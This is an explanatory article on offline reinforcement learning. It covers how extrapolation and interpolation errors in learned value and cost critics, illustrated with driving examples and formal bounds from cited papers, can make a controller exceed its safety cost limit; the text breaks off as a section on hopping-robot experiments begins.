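# Extrapolation and interpolation error in offline reinforcement learning, and how both lead to safety violations

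## What does an agent trained only on recorded data learn, and how is its safety measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a robot's controller or a piece of software, observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and ends up in a new situation. Training adjusts how the agent acts to make its total reward as large as possible. In the usual, online form, the agent gathers its own experience by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience and does not act in the world until training is over.

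Learning from recorded data is most attractive where trial and error could hurt someone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the subject, gives medical treatment as an example. Clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained system treat a patient and would not allow a partly trained one to do so, but treatment histories already record what physicians did and what followed. The drawback is that every figure for how good or dangerous an action is remains an estimate that no trial has checked. These estimates can be wrong because the data lack the action altogether or are too sparse, and in both cases a system estimated to be safe may exceed its safety limit in use.

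### States, actions and values

A driving controller can be learned from the logs of human drivers. Its *state* $s$ is the information it has at a given moment: speed, position in the lane, and the gap to the car ahead. Its *action* $a$ is a steering angle and a pressure on the brake or accelerator. The *reward* $r$ might be the distance covered since the last decision. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The probabilities of the next state $s'$ depend only on the current state and action, which makes the problem a Markov decision process. The learner does not know these probabilities. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a list of recorded steps $(s, a, r, s')$, and the combined behaviour of the drivers who produced it, however different they are, is called the *behaviour policy* $\pi_\beta$.

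Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect in a corridor of five cells, where only reaching the last cell earns a reward of 1. For an agent in the middle cell, both directions are worth 0 when $\gamma = 0$, because neither earns an immediate reward. Both are worth 1 when $\gamma = 1$, because an agent that sets off the wrong way can still turn round and reach the goal. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a step towards the goal is worth 0.9 and a step away about 0.73, so the agent has a reason to take the shorter route.

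These worths are values of the *action-value function*, or Q-function. It gives the expected discounted sum of rewards for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_0] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] + \cdots,$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for $a$ itself and $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards of the steps that follow. The sum runs over the whole future, but it obeys a relation that spans a single step, the Bellman equation: the value of an action now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next. Learning algorithms turn this equation into an update rule. They keep a *critic*, a learned function $\hat{Q}$ that in most current work is a neural network, and for each recorded step they move its estimate part of the way towards a target:

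$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{Q}(s,a) + \eta\left[\,r + \gamma\,\hat{Q}(s',a') - \hat{Q}(s,a)\,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The target $r + \gamma\hat{Q}(s',a')$ contains the critic's own estimate at the next state, and updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*. It is efficient because the learner doesn't have to wait for the end of a journey to update its estimates, but it also passes errors back to earlier states. For example, if the recorded reward is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the critic's estimate at the next state is 60, the target is 56. If the correct value at the next state is 40, the target should be 38, so an error of 20 at the next state causes an error of 18 in the target for the current one.

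The log supplies $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ for the update, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy being trained. This matters a great deal offline because the drivers may never have done anything similar.

That policy is the other half of the *actor-critic* arrangement. The critic scores actions, and the actor (the policy) shifts towards the actions with high scores:

$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\ a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\hat{Q}(s,a)\right].$$

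Training alternates between updating the critic to evaluate the current actor and updating the actor to choose actions that the current critic scores higher. Q-learning, a related method, has no separate actor and takes the highest-scoring action in each state.

### Why a fixed dataset leaves overestimates standing

If the critic overestimates the value of overtaking into a short gap, an online learner soon tries it. The agent brakes hard, collects less reward than the critic predicted, and adds the episode to its data. The next updates then lower the estimate. Online learning corrects such overestimates because the agent goes on to try the actions whose values are inflated.

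Offline, ordinary Q-learning repeatedly maximises its current estimates but cannot collect the experience that would reveal them as too high. *VLM Q-Learning* (2025), a paper on training vision-language models to make decisions, identifies this as the source of the method's trouble. The actor searches for actions with high scores, but a score can be high because the action is good or because the critic is wrong. According to Levine and colleagues, the resulting errors accumulate over the iterations of training.

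A controller could avoid this problem by staying with what the drivers did, but it could then at best match them. To do better it has to act differently somewhere, so the learner must answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, "what if" questions about courses of action that the data do not contain. They also give a result from imitation learning that indicates how much interaction helps. Even a learner that is given the correct action for every recorded state, and so has no values to estimate, may err on a fraction $\epsilon$ of states like those in the data. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes then grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because a single mistake can carry the agent into states unlike any on record, where it keeps making mistakes. If the learner can act, visit new states and receive the correct actions for those too, the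 bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is 10 mistakes and the second is 0.1, leaving aside an additive constant in both.

Offline learning can still work. Levine and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that learned effective strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice on the robot improved the policy considerably.

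### A limit on cost

Reward alone is a poor instrument for safety, because enough progress along the road can outweigh a near miss. The usual remedy is to count harm separately. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which might be 1 for every moment the car spends too close to the one in front and 0 otherwise, and a limit $\kappa$ on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa.$$

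$V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost when the policy $\pi$ drives from a typical starting state. The dataset now records a cost with each step, and a second critic, the cost critic $\hat{Q}_c$, learns from it using the same Bellman update with $c$ in place of $r$. A *safety violation* occurs when the deployed policy's true cost $V_c^\pi$ exceeds $\kappa$, regardless of the estimated cost.

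Most algorithms do not handle the constraint directly. They attach a price to cost, the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$, and solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \kappa).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$, since the term $\lambda\kappa$ is the same for every policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of the expected-cost limit to the fact that cost adds up in the same way as reward, so existing methods carry over. If an overtaking manoeuvre gains 5 units of reward and adds 4 units of cost, the policy takes it when $\lambda$ is below 1.25 and avoids it when $\lambda$ is above 1.25.

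The outer problem sets the price. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, a paper on an offline method of that name, describe the rule: when the current policy violates the limit, $\lambda$ rises and cost weighs more heavily; when the policy is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls. A simple version is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(\hat{V}_c^\pi - \kappa)\right),$$

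where $\eta_\lambda$ is again a step size. The hat on $\hat{V}_c^\pi$ is the weak point. Online, a learner can measure the cost of its current policy by running it. Offline it has only an estimate. Let the limit be 10, the true cost 14 and the estimate 8: the price of cost goes down just when it ought to go up, and the next policy takes more risk than the last.

The procedure is also delicate for reasons unrelated to the data. The critic, actor and multiplier all change at once, each in response to the others, and Lee and colleagues warn that these three intertwined problems can be very unstable in practice. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods tend to oscillate, diverge, or settle on policies so cautious that they earn almost no reward. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety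 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. A violation after deployment may therefore come from the optimiser rather than the dataset.

### Estimating the cost of a policy that nobody has run

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how a new policy would perform from data that another policy collected. The most direct technique, importance sampling, weights each recorded journey by the product of the ratios $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over all its steps, so a journey counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely than the drivers to produce it. The estimate is right on average, provided that the drivers had some chance of doing whatever the new policy does. But if the new policy is twice as likely as the drivers to take each recorded action, a journey of 20 steps gets a weight of about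 a million, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a few such journeys. Levine and colleagues describe refinements that reduce this variance, but judge that it remains too high in many practical problems. The alternative is to train a cost critic for the new policy and read off its values at typical starting states, which avoids the long product but reintroduces bootstrapping errors. Chemingui and colleagues consider off-policy evaluation so unstable that their practical algorithm avoids it, instead choosing the multiplier from a few fixed values by a trial-and-error rule, with no separate evaluation step.

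Errors in estimated cost do more damage than errors in estimated reward. Lee and colleagues explain that a reward estimate serves mainly to choose between actions, so it may be enough for the estimates to rank the actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate must be compared with a fixed limit. Suppose the reward critic values two manoeuvres at 100 and 90 when their true values are 60 and 50. Both estimates are badly wrong, but the agent still chooses the better manoeuvre. If the cost estimate is instead 6 too low and the limit is 10, a policy with an estimated cost of 8 passes the test, but the car incurs a cost of 14 on the road.

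Reward errors are harmless only while they are roughly equal across actions. An error that inflates the value of one action but not its neighbours changes their ranking, and the actor will learn to favour the inflated action. A cost critic that is too low by a constant amount still ranks actions correctly at any given $\lambda$, but it causes the multiplier to settle too low, which is enough by itself to break a cost limit. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues found that constraining the plain cost estimate could lead to severe violations once the policy ran in the real environment.

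### Limits on the average and limits at every step

A limit on expected cost is a limit on an average. If the limit is one unit per journey, a controller that drives 99 journeys without incident and incurs 100 units on the hundredth meets it exactly. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that such a constraint bounds violations in aggregate but does not explicitly address violations at individual states.

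*State-wise* constraints apply at every step instead. Wachi and colleagues list several versions, from the mildest, bounding the expected cost at each time step, to the strictest, requiring the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. In the strictest version, the threshold may change during the episode, like a speed limit along a road. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this version can be impractical in a random environment because the cost of a single step may have no upper bound. Researchers therefore require the constraint to hold with high probability instead.

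The gap between the two families narrows as the limit shrinks. Wachi and colleagues relate the formulations using the fact that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never greater than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If that expected number is at most 0.01 per journey, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 1 per cent. However, small limits are hard to work with offline, and according to Chemingui and colleagues, most earlier methods cannot handle them.

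Looking one step at a time is not enough either, since a car travelling at speed ten metres behind a stationary lorry has incurred no cost yet and is past saving. Keswani and colleagues therefore work with *feasibility*. Let $h(s)$ be positive when a state violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise, and define

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

the worst violation still to come under the policy that does most to avoid it. A state is feasible if $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, which means that some way of driving on from there never violates the constraint. In feasible states their method pursues reward, and in infeasible ones it tries to reduce the violation that is coming. Offline, though, $V_h^*$ is one more quantity that a critic has to learn from the logs by bootstrapping, and the method classifies a state by whether the learned value lies above or below zero. If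 the estimate for the car behind the lorry comes out slightly too low, the controller treats the state as safe and goes on maximising distance covered.

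## What separates extrapolation error from interpolation error?

The feasibility estimate for the car behind the lorry could be too low for two reasons. The logs may include no drivers who were that close at that speed, or only a handful who happened to avoid a crash. Researchers agree that estimates can go wrong in both cases, but they disagree about the names, and some call both "extrapolation error".

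A single state from the driving logs shows the disagreement. A crate lies in the middle of the lane, and 1,000 drivers have met it at the same speed and distance. The action is a steering angle, negative to the left. Of these drivers, 995 steered left at angles between −12 and −8 degrees, and all passed safely. The other five steered right at angles between 8 and 12 degrees. The verge on that side is soft, and one in ten cars that use it skids, but none of these five did. So −10 degrees lies among dense records and 10 degrees among sparse ones. Driving straight on at 0 degrees, which would hit the crate, lies in the gap between the two clusters, and 25 degrees lies beyond all the data.

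### One name for three causes

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) uses "extrapolation error" for any error in learned values caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the behaviour of the policy being trained. It lists three causes. The first is absent data, where the critic has no record of an action and estimates its value from whatever similar records exist. The second is model bias, which arises in a random environment because a finite number of records can misrepresent what tends to follow an action. The third is training mismatch. Training weights each record equally, so the five swerves to the right make up half a per cent of the total, and the critic can fit them badly with almost no increase in its training loss. If the learned policy then always steers right, it relies on the estimates that training did least to correct.

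For problems small enough to store in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues define the error exactly. Let $p_{\mathcal D}(s'\mid s,a)$ be the fraction of records of action $a$ in state $s$ that led to $s'$, and let $Q^\pi_{\mathcal D}$ be the value of the policy in an imaginary world that runs on those fractions. The extrapolation error is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal D}(s,a).$$

The same definition applies to a cost critic. If a skid costs 100 and steering right causes one 10 per cent of the time, the true expected cost of steering right is 10. There is a 59 per cent chance that five records of steering right include no skid, in which case they imply a cost of 0. That estimate is 10 too low even though the action is on record, and under this definition the shortfall is extrapolation error. In a deterministic environment, where an action always has the same result, a single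 record of each action would be enough. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a policy that keeps to recorded actions then has no extrapolation error.

Later papers keep this broad usage. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) uses the table-based definition unchanged. *Interpretable performance analysis towards offline reinforcement learning* (Xi, Tang and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on "extrapolation error" from counts alone. For a state with $N$ records, the bound's leading term is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$, where $N\,\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is the number of times the drivers took the action. The term is 14 times as large at 10 degrees as at −10 degrees, and it grows without limit as the count approaches zero. The same formula therefore covers both scarce and missing data, with no boundary between them.

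Other authors use the term more narrowly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it only for inflated values of actions outside the support of the dataset. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to actions that the dataset supports poorly, which could include the swerve to the right.

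Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the two errors separate names. They place both under "distributional shift" and connect interpolation error with sparse regions and "discontinuities in the inner distributions of the data". Under this distinction, much of what Fujimoto and colleagues call model bias is interpolation error. This clearly includes the swerve to the right, and probably the empty gap too, since it is a break inside the data. But their sparsity measure for tables, $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ with $n$ the number of records, does not distinguish the gap from the region beyond all data, because $n$ is zero in both.

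### Inside or outside the convex hull

A sharper test uses the *convex hull* of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the stretch from the lowest to the highest, and for points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Estimating at a point inside the hull is interpolation, and estimating at a point outside it is extrapolation. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to recorded state-action pairs.

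In the crate example, the hull runs from −12 to 12 degrees. It contains the dense records, the sparse records and the gap, and only 25 degrees lies outside. Driving straight at the crate is the average of a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right, so by this definition it is interpolation.

Some papers that accept the convex-hull geometry still call unrecorded actions inside the hull out-of-distribution (OOD). *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) applies the label to every unrecorded action, but separates those inside the hull from those outside, where it considers estimation much harder. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) holds that it is safe to extend the critic's estimates to OOD actions inside the hull.

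"Safe" here refers to a bound on the critic. Let $x$ be an unrecorded state-action pair, $x_0$ the nearest recorded one and $d$ the distance between them. Li and colleagues prove, for an idealised neural network, that

$$|\hat Q(x) - \hat Q(x_0)| \le C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x_0\|)}\,\sqrt{d} + 2d\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$ as a vector. Inside the hull, $d$ can never exceed the hull's own width, so the critic's output cannot run away. The inequality limits how much the *estimate* changes between a record and a nearby point, however, and puts no limit on how much the *truth* changes. A critic that has seen cheap swerves on both sides of the crate will tend to give a low cost to the angles in between, and this smoothness is the source of the error.

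The bound also depends on distance to the recorded actions, and an action outside the hull can be closer to a record than one inside it. If a driver steered at 12 degrees, an angle of 13 is outside the hull but only one degree from a record. An angle of 0 is inside the hull but at least eight degrees from any record, so the bound is much tighter at 13.

Sometimes the data never vary in some direction. Suppose that all 1,000 drivers steered without touching the brake. If each action is described by its steering and braking, the recorded actions lie on a line. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) uses "extrapolation" only for points further along such a line and proposes "hyperpolation" for points off it. Any use of the brake would be hyperpolation. Braking may well be the best response to a crate, but the records contain no trend in braking for a critic to continue. Offline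 reinforcement learning research has not adopted the term "hyperpolation" and treats such actions as OOD.

### The trouble with many dimensions

A steering angle is one number, but a driving controller may take in hundreds of sensor readings or a camera image. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the data. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely lies inside the hull if there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ data points, and almost surely outside if there are fewer. This threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) also concludes that the number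 of points must grow at least exponentially with the dimension.

A new point is less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the data as the number of dimensions grows, because it must fit between the other points in every direction at once. Real data often have far fewer independent degrees of freedom than raw numbers, but Balestriero and colleagues show that this alone doesn't help. The likelihood depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data, and even a single curve can wind through many dimensions. They also tested a trained image-recognition network's internal representation of images from ImageNet, a collection with about a million training images. When they kept 10 of the representation's 512 numbers, 90 per cent of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 26 per cent for 20 numbers and 1 per cent for 30.

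This makes the geometric definition nearly useless. If nearly every new state-action pair lies outside the hull, nearly every error counts as an extrapolation error, and the definition no longer distinguishes a well-recorded manoeuvre from one that was never recorded. Taking a separate hull of the actions at each state keeps the dimension low, but detailed sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, so most states have only one recorded action and their hull is a single point.

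Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the test should use a compressed representation. He trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in an image classifier's last hidden layer to eight, or even four, while preserving the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all test images then lay inside the hull of the training images. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) holds that both sides are probably right, since a prediction can lie between examples along the curved surface the data occupy and still lie outside their hull.

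Bonnasse-Gahot also compared test images inside the hull with those outside it, using 16 numbers to describe each image so that about half fell inside. Distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes far better than membership of the hull did. The classifier was more likely to be wrong about an image inside the hull but far from any training example, and was usually right about one just outside but close to an example. He studied the classification of digits and small photographs, so the result applies to critics only by analogy, but it favours definitions based on distance to the nearest records.

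### Support and density

The statistical definition is based on the behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$. An action is in the *support* at a state if the behaviour policy had some real chance of taking it there. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu et al., 2025) expresses this as $\pi_\beta(a\mid s) > \varepsilon$ for a small threshold $\varepsilon$. *Density* is the value of $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ itself, so it also measures how common the action is.

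Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argue that a learned policy should stay within the support of the data but need not match their density. If the drivers chose almost at random, a policy that had to copy their frequencies would also drive almost at random, even if it was clear from the logs which choices were good. A policy that only had to stay within the support could take the best recorded action every time. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that an ideal constraint of this kind confines the policy to the support and does not restrict it further.

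A bound from Mao and colleagues shows how much a density constraint can cost. If the learned policy and the behaviour policy never differ by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in the probability of any set of actions, then the learned policy's expected total reward exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a permitted difference of one percentage point, the gain is at most 2, on a scale where the highest possible total is 10. A policy trained on poor drivers would have to remain poor.

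Kumar and colleagues support their argument with a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. One part of it is the loss from excluding good policies, which shrinks as the permitted set grows. The other is the critic's error in each update multiplied by a coefficient $C$, which measures how far the permitted policies can wander from the recorded states. If every permitted policy stays within the support, then

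$$C \le C_\beta\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\varepsilon)}\right),$$

where $C_\beta$ is the coefficient for the behaviour policy alone and $f(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest share of the data that belongs to any state the permitted policies can reach. Density comes back in through $f$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the bracket is about 91 if the rarest such state makes up a tenth of the data, and about 9,000 if it makes up a thousandth.

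The argument also assumes that the critic's error per update stays bounded within the support, which Kumar and colleagues consider reasonable for large neural networks. This assumption is doubtful for steering right, because a network can reproduce the five recorded outcomes perfectly and still miss the one-in-ten chance of a skid. Support matters more than density in determining which actions can be evaluated from the data at all, but density determines how reliable those evaluations are, and enforcing a cost limit depends on both.

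The threshold adds another difficulty, because whether an action lies within the support depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. Steering right makes up 0.5 per cent of the records, so the same data put it within the support when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 per cent but not when $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent.

### Where the empty gap belongs

Driving straight on is therefore interpolation under the hull test but outside the support under the statistical test. The statistical test also leaves some doubt, because a log is only a sample of what drivers might do. If one driver in a thousand failed to notice the crate, there would be a 37 per cent chance that a log of 1,000 drivers contained no such driver. A learner with only the log cannot distinguish an action that drivers never take from a rare one that is absent from the log by chance.

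In practice, a state-action pair can be counted as supported if there are records at it or very near it. Mao and colleagues prove that balls of radius $\rho$ around the recorded actions at a state together match the true support to within $\rho$ with high probability, provided that there are enough independent records and the behaviour policy's support has no small-scale "holes". The number of records required by their theorem grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. Halving $\rho$ at least doubles that number for a steering angle and multiplies it by at least 64 for a robot arm with six joints.

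From here on, *extrapolation error* means estimation error outside this practical support, and *interpolation error* means estimation error within the range the records cover, where records are few or far apart. Error in a wide gap between recorded actions counts as extrapolation error. With a radius of two degrees, we can classify the errors in the crate example as follows.

| Steering angle | Records within two degrees | Convex hull | Practical support | Main source of error |
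|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | 995 | inside | inside | little of either |
| 10° | 5 | inside | inside | interpolation |
| 0° | none | inside | outside | extrapolation |
| 25° | none | outside | outside | extrapolation |

The reason for this choice is that more data affects the two errors differently. A log of 100,000 drivers with the same habits would contain about 500 swerves to the right and some 50 skids, and the cost estimate for swerving right would settle near 10. If none of those drivers drove into the crate, the estimate for 0 degrees would be no better supported than before. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated running robot, where adding more expert data did not fix the critic's overestimates.

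Choosing the radius is a matter of judgement. It should be small where consequences change abruptly, as they do beside a crate, and can be larger on an open road. Filling the narrow gap between records at 9 and 11 degrees is ordinary interpolation.

### Count and distance in a single update

Yao and colleagues bring count and distance into one formula. Their Theorem 1 concerns a single Bellman update at a recorded pair $(s,a)$. It compares the target computed from the records, $\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q$, with the target that the true rewards and transition probabilities would give, $\mathcal B^\pi\hat Q$. With their constants grouped together, the bound is

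$$\left|\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi\hat Q - \mathcal B^\pi\hat Q\right| \;\le\; \frac{C_1}{\sqrt n} \;+\; \frac{\gamma\, C_2}{\sqrt n}\,\max_{s'}\left[\sqrt{m\,d} + 2d\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of records of the pair, $d$ is the distance between the average next actions of the learned policy and the behaviour policy, and $m$ reflects the size of the numbers that describe the next state and action.

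The first term is sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so four times as many records halve it. The second term, which Yao and colleagues label OOD overestimation, grows as the learned policy moves away from the drivers' actions. It is also divided by $\sqrt n$. In the proof, this is because the records give slightly wrong frequencies for the next state, and the resulting error depends on how large the critic's values are there. Those values stay within the range of possible rewards for the drivers' own next actions but may go far above it for unfamiliar ones, and $d$ limits how far.

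The theorem holds with high probability and under strict conditions. The network must be infinitely wide and train in infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. The learned policy must also stay statistically close to the behaviour policy. Yao and colleagues state that they cannot bound the error without this condition.

A weakness of $d$ is that it measures the distance between averages. If the drivers had split evenly between left and right, their average angle would have been 0, so a policy that drove straight at the crate would have had $d = 0$, even though the closeness condition excludes that policy.

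A more important limit is that both targets in the comparison use the same critic, so the bound covers errors in the recorded rewards and frequencies but not errors in $\hat Q$ at the next state. With unlimited records of $(s,a)$, both terms of the bound vanish. Even then, if the learned policy's next action is one that no driver took and the critic overrates it, bootstrapping carries that error into the target.

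## How do actions outside the data lead to unsafe behaviour?

An overrated action can distort a policy's choices long before the agent can take it. Suppose a car that stays on the road passes through four junctions, A, B, C and D, and earns no reward until it leaves D. Every logged driver who reached D turned left, which is worth 5. Turning right leads to a dead end and is worth 0, but no driver tried it, and the critic estimates its value at 10. Many other drivers took an exit at A, which is worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of staying on the road is multiplied by 0.9 for each junction before D.

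| Junction | Estimated value of staying on the road | True value with a left turn at D |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 4.5 |
| B | 8.1 | 4.05 |
| A | 7.29 | 3.65 |

With correct values, the car would take the exit at A, because 6 is more than 3.65. Under the learned policy, it drives on because 7.29 is more than 6, then turns right at D and earns nothing. The values of the steps from A to D are wrong even if the dataset contains each step thousands of times, with the right rewards and next states. Counting the records of the car's first three actions would therefore not reveal the problem. A longer route to D would not help much either, because with a discount factor of 0.99, more than a third of the false value would remain after 100 steps.

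### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even an unbiased critic can produce an estimate as wrong as 10. Suppose there are ten untried actions at D, all worth 0, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about 6, which is enough to beat the left turn. With 100 untried actions, it averages about 10. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error is not necessarily positive, but maximising over the estimates can produce a persistent overestimate. Underestimates do less damage to safety, since a policy does not take an action that the critic underrates and loses only the reward it might have earned.

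The arithmetic is simplified, because a neural network makes similar errors at neighbouring steering angles, so 100 angles do not give 100 independent chances of a high estimate. This similarity causes a different problem, which Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) describe in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*. Training raises the value of a recorded action towards an inflated target. Because the network is smooth, this can also raise the value of the untried action that inflated the target, which makes the next target even higher.

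A critic with a single adjustable number $w$ can show the effect. It estimates the value of driving from C to D as $w$ and the value of the right turn at D as $1.2w$, and neither action earns a reward. The target at C is $0.9 \times 1.2w = 1.08w$, so each full update raises $w$ by 8 per cent. After nine updates $w$ has doubled, and after 100 it is more than 2,000 times its starting value, although the true value is 0. If the estimate for the right turn were $1.1w$, each update would multiply $w$ by 0.99 and the error would slowly shrink towards 0. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can diverge in this way.

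One record of the right turn would stop the growth, because its target of 0 would pull $w$ back down. An online agent would soon collect that record by trying the turn. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, saw extrapolation error in online training when they gave the critic of a simulated four-legged robot a much larger input that depended on the action. Performance dipped when the estimated values jumped, but it kept rising overall. Feedback from the environment corrected the estimates, so it was enough to limit the targets to the range of values seen in the data until then. An offline learner can apply the same limit, but it gets no new feedback to correct its estimates.

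### How the error passes from step to step

Fujimoto and colleagues show that their table-based extrapolation error $\epsilon(s,a)$ obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon(s,a) ={}& \sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-p_{\mathcal D}(s'\mid s,a)\big]\Big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi_{\mathcal D}(s',a')\Big)\\
&+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a').
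\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the error that arises at this step. For each next state, it takes the difference between the true probability $p$ and the recorded fraction $p_{\mathcal D}$ and weights it by that state's estimated value. The second line is the error carried back from later steps. If an action has no records, the definition treats it as leading to an imaginary end state, with a reward equal to the critic's initial estimate.

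At junction D, the right turn therefore has an error of 0 − 10 = −10, where the minus sign means that the estimate is too high. The records describe the step from C to D correctly, so that step adds no new error, but its estimate still carries an error of 0.9 × (−10) = −9 from D. By A, the error is −7.29. The error passed back from D is proportional to $\pi(a'\mid s')$, the probability that the policy chooses the untried action. If the policy turned right only one time in ten, the error at C would be −0.9. Maximisation raises this probability to 1 because it always selects the action with the highest estimate.

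It follows from the recursion that, in a deterministic environment, a policy has no extrapolation error under every possible reward function if and only if it keeps to recorded actions. At least one such policy exists if the dataset consists of complete trajectories and includes the starting state. Because the result covers every reward function, it also holds for a cost function, so the policy's estimated cost equals its true cost. This guarantee applies to values stored in tables, not to neural networks.

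*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) derives a similar recursion that compares the estimate with the value of the best possible policy. It has an extra term for the difference between the learned policy's choices and the best policy's, but the inherited error again shrinks only by the factor $\gamma$ at each step. For a fixed policy, further training on the same records does not reduce this error.

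An agent that can choose any action may choose badly even if its values for the recorded actions are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues show this with two states and two actions, where only action 1 in state 0 earns a reward, of 1. The log contains only optimal behaviour: action 1 in state 0, which leads to state 1, and action 0 in state 1, which leads back. They apply an older method that estimates an action's value by averaging over records of the same action in similar states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it correctly values the recorded actions at 5.26 and 4.74. But because there is only one record of each action, it also assigns 5.26 to action 1 in state 1, where that action was never tried and earns nothing. In state 1, the agent therefore prefers action 1 to the correct action 0, even though no training target included the value of an untried action.

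### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard actor-critic method, DDPG, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In each experiment, one agent collected data by acting, and a second agent learned from that data without acting.

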